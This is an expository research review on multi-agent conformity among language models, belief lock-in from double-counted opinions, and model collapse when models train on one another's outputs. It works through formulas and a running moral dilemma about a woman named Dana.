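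A model in a group can be influenced by another model's intelligence, and perhaps by its apparent success, as well as by how many models hold a view. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that in more than 2,500 simulated debates on five contentious topics, agents told to start as neutral centrists tended to side with the larger group or with more intelligent agents. *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in simulated games changed their values to match those of an agent that seemed to be doing well, and that values then quickly converged. A minority view may therefore survive if the strongest model holds it, but a strong model's mistakes may also spread.

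### Distortion at the start

A population's values can look very different after many conversations even if the conversations changed few minds. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed each persona on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, each played the personas in discussions of topics such as retirement age and AI in recruitment. Each agent had about six conversations and kept a summary of earlier ones.

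Fewer than half of the personas clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. After that, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas, 3.9% of Gemini's and 6.4% of Gemma's drifted. Yet the share of personas with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8% as assigned to 13.0% for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini and 6.6% for Gemma. Many moderates ended up with traditional and survival-oriented values. Several combinations that had been rare also became more common, so the population did not converge on one type.

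Comparing only the assigned and final values would overstate how much discussion changed the population, because much of the difference comes from models failing to play their assigned roles. In a smaller test that removed details such as age, religion and occupation from the prompts, 71% of GPT-4o's personas expressed their assigned values, up from 44%. But the first measurement already covers two conversations with other agents. Any influence in those conversations would count as a failure to play the role, so the drift figures may understate the effect of discussion. A questionnaire before the first conversation would distinguish early influence from role-playing failures.

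### Influence or second thoughts

A model that changes its verdict after a discussion might have changed it anyway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows how easily verdicts on Reddit dilemmas change. Adding a trivial detail, such as that a conversation took place over breakfast, reversed 6.9% of verdicts, more than half the 11.6% reversed by adding that most people the poster had talked to thought the poster had overreacted.

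The debates about blame have the same problem. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each model alone on all 1,000 dilemmas, three times. The solo verdicts differed from the model's first verdicts in the debates in 13% to 15% of cases for GPT-4.1, 22% to 29% for Claude and 46% to 47% for Gemini, though the model had not seen another's answer in either setting. Claude's and Gemini's revision rates in debate, 28% to 41%, are therefore weaker evidence of influence than they seem. The comparison isn't exact, because the solo prompt did not mention a debate, and a model in a later round can see its own earlier answer, which may make it less likely to change its verdict.

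*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) provides a better control. Five agents first answered multiple-choice questions independently. The researchers then had each agent reconsider its answer without seeing the others' and, in separate conditions, after seeing either the others' answers alone or their full reasoning. Of 5,200 cases, 1,923 (37%) changed without any information from peers. The researchers excluded these and counted conformity only among the remaining 3,277:

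strict conformity rate = stable answers that switch to a peer's answer / all stable answers

An answer is stable if the model keeps it when asked to reconsider without seeing another model's answer. In Dana's case, a researcher can ask a model whether Dana should lie, then ask it to reconsider, and separately ask it to reconsider after another model says no. If the model drops its "yes" only after seeing the other model's "no", that answer probably caused the change. If it drops its "yes" in both conditions, the change isn't evidence of influence. Some answers change at random, so a single run can misclassify a case and each condition needs repeating.

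None of the moral studies above applied this exact test, but some of their results are hard to explain by instability alone. Reversing the speaking order raised immediate agreement between Claude and GPT-4.1 from about 40% to nearly 90% on the same dilemmas. In the Moral Machine debates, models that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing their vote. This result is weaker evidence, because a model may already be less certain about a vote that few others share. The evidence supports the view that models influence each other's moral verdicts, but the share of changed verdicts overstates this influence.

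Even when models do influence one another, much of what looks like deference to a group could be a response to repeated text. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six open models on factual and reasoning questions that the models had already answered correctly. When asked again, the models switched to a wrong answer in 10.3% of cases. When the prompt repeated a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, they switched in 66.5%. The distinction may not matter for diversity, since the minority view disappears either way. But if the models are responding to repeated text, hiding who gave an answer would do little to protect the minority view.

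Peer pressure still affects newer models. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 on estimates in financial audits, with a neutral message as the control. A challenge from a peer significantly shifted the average estimate in seven of twelve settings. But the GPT-6 models did not lower any estimate when the client's finance chief pushed for management's preferred figure. They apparently discounted pressure from someone with an obvious interest in the result. Another model in a discussion of Dana's lie would usually have no such interest, so its view might meet less resistance.

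### Whether discussion improves the reasons

Defenders of discussion can reply that models should sometimes change their minds, for example after hearing that Dana's friend drives a school bus. On factual questions, discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also introduce them. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured how often a model endorsed a falsehood on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The rate was 14.2% when the model answered alone, 9.0% after it read correct answers from peers and 32.6% after it read wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in its title. On the TruthfulQA figures, reading peers helps only if they are wrong less than about 22% of the time, and nobody can calculate how often peers are wrong about a moral question.

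Making models more resistant to peer pressure does not solve this. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) scored methods on whether a model kept a correct answer under pressure from wrong peers and whether it accepted a correction from right ones. Methods that made models better at keeping correct answers generally made them worse at accepting corrections. The exception, within limits, was having the model reason through the question before answering, which gave it its own argument to compare with its peers' answers. Moral questions often have no derivation to check, but a model could still form a view on loyalty, honesty and the friend's job before reading any other model's view.

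Experiments could also test whether arguments persuade models. One group of models could read only another model's verdict on Dana, and a second group only its reasons. If the verdict alone changes their answers as much as the reasons do, the reasons contribute little. Researchers could write equally strong cases for lying and for honesty, much as Blandfort and colleagues pointed the same cue in both directions. The cases would need to be the same length, since each additional 100 words of argument in the Moral Machine debates was associated with about five times the odds of a changed vote, though this may be partly because harder dilemmas produced longer arguments.

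### Voting before discussion

A simple precaution is to have each model record its verdict and reasons before it sees the others'. This keeps the first speaker from swaying the others, which matters for a model like GPT-4.1 that follows earlier speakers but rarely changes a verdict it has already given. It also gives researchers a baseline for measuring what the discussion changed.

However, an independent first vote does not keep the models' views diverse. The five models in the Moral Machine study voted privately first and still ended up almost unanimous. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, the model's own first answer stayed in the chat while it read the answers of six simulated peers, and it was still easier to mislead than to correct. A first vote can also make a model too reluctant to change its answer. GPT-4.1 kept its view in the parallel debates while the other models gave up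 theirs, and there is no evidence that GPT-4.1 had the better arguments.

Developers also cannot easily repair the damage afterwards. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) argues that filtering out harmful changes after a discussion requires a model to know whether its original answer was correct, and recommends acting before models revise their answers. Developers therefore need to keep the first votes as part of the result, rather than use them only to start a debate.

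Suppose three of five models initially answer that Dana should lie and two answer that she should not. After discussion, all five answer that she should lie. A system that reports only the final verdict would show Dana only that the models agree. It could instead report the original three-to-two split and the argument that changed the two models' answers, so that Dana can judge whether the argument was good. If all five are copies of one model, though, even their original answers are not five independent judgments.

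## Feedback loops that count the same evidence twice

Suppose one model sends another the judgment that Dana should lie, and the second, which had no judgment of its own, repeats this in different words. If the first model treats the reply as an independent judgment, it counts its own judgment twice and becomes more confident, although neither model has received any new information about Dana's friend.

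Engineers call the mistake of counting the same evidence twice "data incest", and *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) illustrates how it can arise among language models. People make a similar mistake called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as treating one's own information and a model's advice as independent when they overlap.

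*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) analyzes what happens when the mistake repeats every round. It focuses on a loop in which developers train a chatbot on users' opinions, the chatbot passes those opinions on to users, and the users' later messages help train the next version. But its main theorem covers any group of agents, so it can also describe five models discussing Dana's case.

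### Private and aggregate beliefs

In the theorem, every agent estimates the same unknown number, μ. For the five models, μ could be how acceptable Dana's lie is, if that has a true value. In each round, every agent makes its own measurement of μ. These measurements are noisy but right on average.

Each agent keeps two beliefs. Its private belief is the average of its own measurements. Its aggregate belief combines its private belief with the other agents' reports, and agents report only their aggregate beliefs.

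Every belief has a precision, which is 1 divided by its variance and expresses how confident the agent is. If a single measurement has a variance of 1, an estimate's precision equals the number of measurements behind it. To combine two independent estimates, Bayes' rule adds their precisions and weights each estimate by its precision. For example, an estimate of 0.8 based on three measurements and one of 0.4 based on a single measurement combine to 0.7, with a precision of 4.

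The trust matrix W lists how much of each other agent's precision an agent accepts. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other agent, 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value, and 0.3 means treating ten reported measurements as three. The aggregate beliefs then follow two equations:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

q(t+1) ν(t+1) = p(t+1) m(t+1) + W [q(t) ν(t)]

m and p are the private estimates and their precisions, ν and q are the aggregate estimates and their precisions, and the products are taken agent by agent. In the DeGroot model, each row of W sums to 1 because agents replace their opinions with an average. In this model, the weights determine how much confidence an agent adds to its own, so a row can sum to more than 1.

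This rule would be right if the other agents' beliefs were independent of the agent's own, but those beliefs already include what the agent told them earlier. Suppose agent A makes one measurement, agent B makes none, and each accepts the other's stated estimate and precision without adjustment. B adopts A's estimate with a precision of 1, the precision of a single measurement. A then adds B's precision to its own and acts as if it had two measurements. Two exchanges later it acts as if it had three, and the number keeps growing without limit.

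If A and B instead give each other a weight of 0.5, A's measurement comes back at a quarter of its strength, then at a sixteenth. A's precision levels off at 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33, so A is still overconfident, but only by a third.

### Why early errors win

Whether the overconfidence levels off depends on the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This is the factor by which each further round of exchange eventually multiplies the confidence already in circulation. Qiu and colleagues' theorem states that when the radius is below 1, every agent's aggregate belief converges on the truth with probability 1. When it is above 1, at least one agent has no chance of converging on the truth, and if W is invertible, none of them has. (The paper's equation prints the symbol for the private estimate, but an average of unbiased measurements always approaches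 the truth. The result concerns aggregate beliefs.)

When all agents give each other the same weight, the radius is that weight times the number of other agents. Five models that give each other a weight of 0.3 have a radius of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and lock in. At a weight of 0.2, the radius is 0.8 and they don't lock in.

The reason is how the weight of a measurement changes with age. Each model counts all its own measurements again in every round, while the earlier counts keep circulating. In the group's average at round t, a measurement from round s therefore has the weight

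(r^(t−s+1) − 1) / (r − 1)

where r is the radius. A new measurement always enters with a weight of 1. When r is 0.8, an old one never reaches a weight of more than 5. When r is 1.2, the weight of an old measurement grows exponentially, so after 50 rounds one from the first round counts about 45,000 times as much as the newest.

| Five models | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 0.8 | 1.2 |
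| Measurements the group has made after 50 rounds | 250 | 250 |
| Measurements each model acts as if it had | 230 | 273,000 |
| Influence of the first ten rounds, after 50 rounds | 22% | 84% |
| Influence of the first ten rounds, after 1,000 rounds | 1% | 84% |

At a weight of 0.2, the first ten rounds gradually lose their influence, so the effect of bad luck in those rounds fades. At 0.3, they keep 84% of the influence forever. More evidence per round makes the early measurements more accurate but doesn't prevent this, because the radius depends only on the weights.

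The models in both groups end up agreeing, so the loss of diversity doesn't show which group has locked in. Running the loop several times could show this, because a group with a radius below 1 approaches the same answer each time, while a locked-in group settles on different ones, as the eight worlds did in Salganik and colleagues' music experiment.

A locked-in group may still be close to the truth, since the theorem rules out only exact convergence. At a weight of 0.3, the five models' final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 55 independent measurements, but at a weight of 1, it is only as accurate as an average of about eight. At both weights, the models' confidence keeps growing but their accuracy does not.

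Suppose the models' measurements of how acceptable the lie is average 0.8 for ten rounds. Dana then adds that the friend drives a school bus, and the measurements average 0.1 from then on. The group with weights of 0.2 eventually comes down to 0.1. The group with weights of 0.3 settles at about 0.69, and it would hardly have moved if Dana had mentioned the bus after 50 rounds. Real models might discard the earlier ratings because they were about a different case, but these equations can't represent that.

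For one chatbot and many users who don't talk to each other, the condition for lock-in is

(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives each user and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the chatbot. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But they also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot gives each of 100 users a weight of 1/100, the group locks in only if users trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. The theorem can't tell us which of these is closer to reality.

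### A simulated authority

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, these agents consulted an "authority" and updated their opinions. The prompts described the authority as an expert, but it was another copy of the same model and based its views on theirs.

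The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On every topic, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they started in two camps with an average score near 0.5 and ended close to 0.9 after 200 rounds.

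These results show convergence, but they are weak evidence for the theorem's explanation of it. The agents never received new evidence, so the simulation couldn't test whether they would resist it. Qiu and colleagues leave that test to future work. The prompt also told agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which may have pushed them toward extreme positions. Copies of one model can also converge without influencing each other, as Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found with claude-opus-5.

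In a simpler version, the agents followed Bayes' rule and only the authority was a language model. The agents started with a probability of 0.5 that Barack Obama was a good president and ended at 0.89. They had no political leanings of their own, so the shift may have come from the authority.

In an earlier design, described in the paper's appendix, simulated users questioned a tutor and then updated a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic came to dominate the list. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the 100-item limit. They concluded that the limit had been the main cause, because it discarded whatever users ranked lowest, and they dropped the design. A memory that keeps only the most popular items can therefore reduce diversity even without double counting.

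### A year of chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, in which related concepts share a small branch. Their diversity score is 1 if the concepts in a set are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

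If a feedback loop were narrowing people's ideas, the concepts in their messages should become less diverse over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. The diversity of all concepts fell in both groups.

They also expected the trend to bend downward whenever the site switched to a new version, since developers train new versions on more recent human data. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt bend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches they could examine. For one of these, an update of GPT-3.5-turbo, the result was not significant on several other measures, and on one of those the trend bent slightly upward.

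The site's mix of users may have changed at the same time, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. The estimated effect of version updates on a user's diversity was negative on all six measures, but significant on only two. On the main measure, p was 0.07, and on another it was 0.98. Qiu and colleagues call this moderate support for their hypothesis and describe the evidence as a whole as preliminary. I would call the support weaker than moderate, because three dates are very few and other things can change on the same day.

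Even a clear result would be weak evidence about moral judgment, because the score measures which subjects people raise, not their opinions on those subjects. Two users who disagree about Dana would both mention honesty, friendship and alcohol, so they would count as nearly identical. A bend at a version switch also can't show that the new version had learned from users, since the new version could answer in a way that leads people to ask about fewer subjects.

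### Whether models count repeated opinions

The theorem assumes that agents add up repeated opinions as if each were new. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this assumption with news reports. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports, and measured how many each model accepted as true.

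| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Identical, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports | Differently worded, with a note that they are rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

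The two small models counted copies as confirmation even when told that the copies had one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more convinced by three copies than by one report, and it accepted none of the claims when told that the copies shared a source. But it accepted every claim presented in three different wordings, and still accepted 36% when told that the versions were rewrites. The results for rewrites are more relevant to a conversation about Dana, because a model's opinion will usually return in different words.

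None of this quite matches the theorem's arithmetic, in which every repetition adds confidence. When Metales and colleagues raised the number of identical reports from three to ten, the two small models accepted fewer claims. Kawada and Kellis's *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, in arithmetic tests, most models heavily discounted an exact repetition. But it also found that models are more easily persuaded by an error they were already likely to make, and an opinion that started with the model is likely to be of this kind.

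Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the loop in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, a yes-or-no question with some evidence, then repeatedly quoted each model's own latest probability back to it in new reports. Although the prompt stated which reports merely relayed earlier ones, after eight relays the models' answers had shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move a probability of 60% to 80% or to 36%. Most of the shift came in the first four relays and then leveled off, whereas in a locked-in group confidence would have kept growing.

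Huang and colleagues reduced the shift by about 90% by training the models to keep their answer when a report adds no evidence and to change it when one does. The trained models still responded to new evidence. The training worked because the prompts included a reliable record of where each report came from. Without such a record, the problem has no general solution. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that it isn't always possible to tell from reports alone whether they come from one source or several, because both cases can produce identical reports. In Bara's experiment, treating 32 reports from a single source as independent reduced the share of error ranges that contained the true value from 94% to 26%.

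Telling models to count each source only once can make their estimates less accurate. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on problems whose correct probabilities could be calculated. When several reports from one source had independent errors, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol followed the instruction exactly, which made them discard useful evidence and move further from the correct answer. For claude-haiku-5-5, the instruction helped when the reports were copies and hurt when they were independent. Two models that both oppose Dana's lie may be repeating each other or may have noticed different problems with it, and a fixed rule treats both cases the same way.

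### If there is no true value

The theorem defines failure as missing the truth, and a moral question may have no true answer, but the theorem's account of influence still applies. If each measurement is a fresh look at Dana's case, a group with a radius below 1 eventually gives every round similar influence, while a locked-in group gives nearly all the influence to whichever considerations came up first. That seems like a fault even if no answer is correct, because an argument shouldn't count more just for coming early. Outcomes in De Marzo and colleagues' populations also depended on where they started, but they depended on the starting majority rather than the order in which evidence arrived.

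The assumption that measurements are right on average is harder to apply to language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. As in the DeGroot model, no choice of weights removes a bias that all five models share, and here re-examining the case would only confirm that bias.

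Researchers can test for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favor of what one already thinks, without knowing the correct answer. If a model updates properly, knowing its current view should not help anyone predict which way it will change next, because a predictable change should already be part of that view. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures entrenchment by violations of this rule. If models that start out mildly in favor of Dana's lie reliably become more so after hearing from each other, they are probably counting some evidence twice.

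The equations also suggest that models could undo lock-in by trusting each other less. Their private beliefs never absorb anyone else's opinion, so all the evidence survives there even after the group locks in. If the five models lowered their weights from 0.3 to 0.2 after 50 rounds, the locked-in belief would shrink by a fifth each round, and after another 50 rounds it would have less than 1% of the influence. This works only if each model keeps a record of what it concluded on its own, which a model retrained on other models' outputs may not have.

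## Models trained on one another's outputs

Retraining a model on other models' outputs can overwrite its earlier judgments. How much variety remains depends largely on how much human writing developers keep in the training data and on which models learn from which.

### Replacing human text or keeping it

The best-known experiment used a single line of models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from those articles. They trained the next model on these continuations, had it continue the same passages, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

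Shumailov and colleagues use the term "model collapse" for the degeneration that occurs when successive models are trained on earlier models' output. Rare content disappears first because a finite sample of a model's output may contain none of it, leaving the next model no examples to learn from. A model may also be too simple to represent its data, or training may not find the best fit, and each generation passes these errors to the next. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

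Developers rarely throw away their human data. Vu and colleagues found that the developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models tended to reuse old training data and add new text from the web, at least while they still published their sources. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that the squared error of linear models grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed below a fixed limit when the new data was added to the old. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the second result to a broad family of statistical models.

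The number in that title comes from a short calculation. Suppose a developer estimates an average from a batch of human data, generates an equally large batch around the estimate, estimates the average again, and keeps going. Each batch adds a sampling error with the same variance, v. If each batch replaces the last, the total variance after t generations is v × t. If the developer keeps every batch, the newest one makes up only 1/t of the data, so its error adds only v/t²:

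v (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 v

The total error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times the error from the human batch alone, even though the human share of the data shrinks towards zero.

Researchers disagree about whether that share can safely shrink. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an earlier proof of stability assumed a minimum share of human data, a condition that is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary. Others maintain that any lasting share of synthetic data does critical damage. They disagree partly because some use "collapse" only for an error that grows forever, while others use it for any serious loss of performance.

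### How a view can disappear by chance

Suppose 90% of a model's verdicts say that Dana should lie and 10% dissent. Each new generation learns from n verdicts sampled from the previous one and reproduces whatever shares it finds, without preferring either side. If p is the share of dissent, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The expected value of p(1 − p), which is half the pairwise disagreement, therefore shrinks a little each time:

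expected p(1 − p) in the next generation = (1 − 1/n) × current p(1 − p)

If each model learns from 100 verdicts sampled from the previous model, the expected probability that two randomly drawn verdicts differ halves in about 69 generations. With 20 verdicts, it halves in about 14. Rare views can disappear much sooner. A view that appears in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once it is absent, later models can't recover it from their predecessors' outputs.

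In the long run, each loop ends up with only one verdict. Sampling doesn't change the expected share of dissent, which stays at 10%, so dissent becomes unanimous in 10% of loops and disappears from the other 90%. Shumailov and colleagues make the same argument for any set of possible outputs. Copying without bias thus destroys diversity but gives the majority no advantage beyond its original share. If developers ran many such loops separately, every loop would become unanimous, but about 10% of all verdicts would still dissent, so a study that pooled the loops would find no change in the share of dissent.

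If developers released a new generation every six months, 69 generations would take about 35 years and 14 would take seven. Training sets contain trillions of words, so chance alone should take far longer to remove a common view on a common question. But a training set may contain few independent verdicts on a dilemma as specific as Dana's, and a hundred rewordings of one answer are closer to one independent verdict than to a hundred.

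Biased copying homogenizes outputs much faster than unbiased copying. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuation, so their loop favored common content in addition to losing rare content by chance. For one-word answers, a model at a temperature of 1 gives each answer in proportion to its probability, so 10% dissent stays at 10% on average. At a temperature of 0.9, dissent falls to 8% after one generation, 2.4% after five and 0.2% after ten, however many verdicts each generation learns from. This majority amplification comes from an ordinary generation setting. Selecting which outputs to keep can also introduce bias, even when sampling follows the model's probabilities.

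### What human data changes

Human data comes from outside the loop and keeps pulling the models back towards that data. The table shows how much of the original p(1 − p) remains on average in the long run if each generation learns from 100 or 20 new verdicts and copies without bias.

| What each generation learns from | 100 new verdicts | 20 new verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's verdicts | 0% | 0% |
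| 1% fresh human verdicts, the rest from the previous model | 66% | 27% |
| 10% fresh human verdicts, the rest from the previous model | 95% | 78% |
| The original human verdicts and all model verdicts since | 99% | 97% |

In the last row, the human share falls below 1% after 100 generations, yet almost all the variety remains. By then the pool is so large that one more batch hardly changes it. In the second row, human verdicts always make up 1% of the data, but a third or more of the variety is lost. The loss of variety therefore depends on how much each generation can change the mix, and the percentage of human data is a poor guide to that.

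Keeping all old human verdicts prevents minority views from disappearing by chance, but it also preserves outdated views, a drawback that a measure of variety doesn't show. Suppose people reconsider, and half of them now think that Dana should tell the truth. If a developer with 50 batches of old verdicts adds one batch of 100 new human verdicts, the share of dissent rises only from 10% to 10.8%. In a loop with 10% fresh human data and no old data, dissent rises to 14% in one generation and reaches 30%, halfway to the new level, in about seven.

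The human share of the training text could also keep falling even as new human text is added. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this by adding the same amount of new human text at each of six stages while the latest model rewrote all the older text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They slowed the decline in performance by changing the training objective so that a model learns nothing from a word it already predicts with high confidence, for example above 90%. They estimated that models could then tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data. For moral questions, the new objective might protect minority answers, but it could also stop a model from becoming as certain as it should be that slavery is wrong.

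### Learning from other developers' data

When more than one developer trains models, synthetic text can give a model information it would not otherwise have. Vu and colleagues studied this with three kinds of data. Public data, such as a web crawl, is available to every developer. Private data belongs to one developer, who never shares it. Generated data comes from all the developers' latest models, and everyone can collect it.

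Two numbers set the mix. α is the share of newly generated data in each update, and β is the private share of the human data that the developer reuses. Each model therefore learns from

- private data, with a share of (1 − α)β,
- public data, with a share of (1 − α)(1 − β), and
- generated data, with a share of α, divided equally among the models.

If both numbers are 0.5, for example, a quarter of the data is private, a quarter is public, and half is generated.

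Vu and colleagues began with three copies of OPT-350m, a larger relative of the model that Shumailov and colleagues used. One copy had a private dataset of science exam questions, another had school mathematics problems, and the third had general school science questions. Books served as the public data. The researchers ran 15 generations of training, giving each model 12,500 examples per generation, and tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for both α and β. They then tested every model on all three kinds of questions.

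Without generated data, each model did worse on the other models' subjects than on its own. When half the data was generated, all the models did about equally well on each subject, whatever the value of β. In one comparison, a model's loss (its prediction error) on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the loss of the model trained on that subject. The models improved because the generated text contained some of what the models that produced it had learned from their private data. Learning from the same text also made them more alike.

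The study's mathematical analysis uses linear regression, where each model's estimate is a weighted combination of the estimates that the public dataset and each private dataset would produce alone. At first, a model gives no weight to other developers' private data. Training on generated data adds that weight, and if every model ends up with the same weights, they all make the same predictions on average. In simulations with four developers, small to moderate values of α made the models more accurate, especially when they relied heavily on private data. At α = 1, the updates contain no human data and the error grows with every generation, as it does when a single model trains on its own outputs.

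Two models can each get 60% of a test right while making different mistakes, so the experiment shows that the models' abilities became more alike but is weaker evidence that their judgments did. The benefit could carry over to moral questions. If one developer's model is trained on conversations with addiction counselors, its answers might teach other models what losing a job can do to someone who has just relapsed. The models' verdicts on Dana might then converge because they had all learned something relevant.

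Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models withstand repeated training on model outputs better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and trained them. They then pooled and shuffled the models' outputs and divided them among the models for the next round of training. After each round, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real articles better.

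A single model did best only at the start. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, while the group of 16 began badly but improved. With a larger model, the single model deteriorated more sharply, and a group of 16 did best. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real articles in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed how many models worked best.

Hodel and West suggest two reasons. A model's output contains little that is new to that model, but it may be useful to another. And once the data has become poor, training on less of it damages a model less, which favors larger groups because each member gets a smaller portion. The second reason doesn't involve different points of view. In this study, diversity means the number of models, and perplexity can't show whether those models still differ after ten rounds of learning from the same pool.

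### Who learns from whom

Both studies let every model learn from all the others. In practice, a developer may distill from one competitor, train on its own older models or avoid synthetic text in some languages. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such arrangements as a directed graph, in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second learns from the first's outputs. In every round, each model with incoming arrows retrains on fresh data from the sources of those arrows. A source with no incoming arrows never changes. It can be a supply of human data or a frozen model, which its developer no longer updates.

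Wu and colleagues define a model as collapsing if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of human data grows without limit. They prove for linear regression, and in a large-sample version for many other statistical models, that the graph determines which models collapse. A model that keeps updating collapses if it doesn't learn from any unchanging source, either directly or through other models. So does any model that learns, directly or indirectly, from such a model. All other models avoid collapse, provided they would have been similarly accurate if trained on human data.

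Their six-model example shows how this works:

| Model | Learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Never changes |
| 2 | Nothing | Never changes |
| 3 | Models 1 and 2 | Does not collapse |
| 4 | Itself | Collapses |
| 5 | Models 2 and 4 | Collapses |
| 6 | Model 3 | Does not collapse |

Model 6 learns only from synthetic text but avoids collapse because its information comes from models 1 and 2 by way of model 3. Model 5 collapses despite having direct access to an unchanging source, because it also absorbs a fixed share of model 4's error. That error grows without limit, since model 4 adds a new error in every round and never corrects the old ones. In another example, a model collapses even though nearly all its training data could be human. Including human data in a model's training may therefore not prevent collapse if the rest of the data comes from a loop that has none.

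Letting one more model in a group learn from another can cause the whole group to deteriorate. In one simulated group, four models learned from one another and from a frozen fifth, and one of the four also used human data. Over 50 rounds, every model's squared error stayed within five times the human-data benchmark. When the fifth model instead learned from one of the others, all five deteriorated, and the largest error passed 80 times the benchmark. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar contrast, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

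Moral verdicts don't fit this definition perfectly, because a share of verdicts can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. Suppose model 4 starts with 10% dissent about Dana and learns only from its own verdicts. By chance, its dissent eventually reaches either 0% or 100%. If model 5 takes half its verdicts from model 4 and half from a source that stays at 10%, it ends up near 5% or near 55%. Model 5's error stays finite, but its result depends heavily on chance in model 4's training loop, which model 5's developer may know nothing about.

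The theorem treats a frozen model as being as stable as a supply of human data, which is an important weakness for moral judgment. Suppose a frozen model says 90% of the time that Dana should lie. Two other models start at 30% and 50%, and in every round each takes half its verdicts from the frozen model and half from the other. After four rounds, they are at about 86% and 88%, and they continue towards 90%. Neither collapses, since both have a stable source, but both lose their original views and take on the frozen model's, whether or not any human majority shares it. In the DeGroot model, an agent that never updates has the same influence over everyone who listens to it, directly or through others.

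Wu and colleagues assume that a frozen model learned from a representative human sample, so it differs from people only by chance. Real models also differ from people because of their alignment training and the choice of training text. An old open model that many developers still use to generate synthetic text could therefore keep a group of models stable around its own bias. Adding more updating models wouldn't help, since they would all drift towards that same old model.

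### When models are supposed to differ

The theories of Vu and Wu and their colleagues measure statistical error on a target that all the models share. A regression has one correct set of numbers, which ideally every model finds, so complete agreement can be a sign of success. The target could also be a distribution, such as a population in which 60% of people favor Dana's lie and 40% oppose it. The models would then succeed if each reproduced the 60–40 split. In both cases, when models with different moral views become the same, the theory counts this as a loss only if the error also grows.

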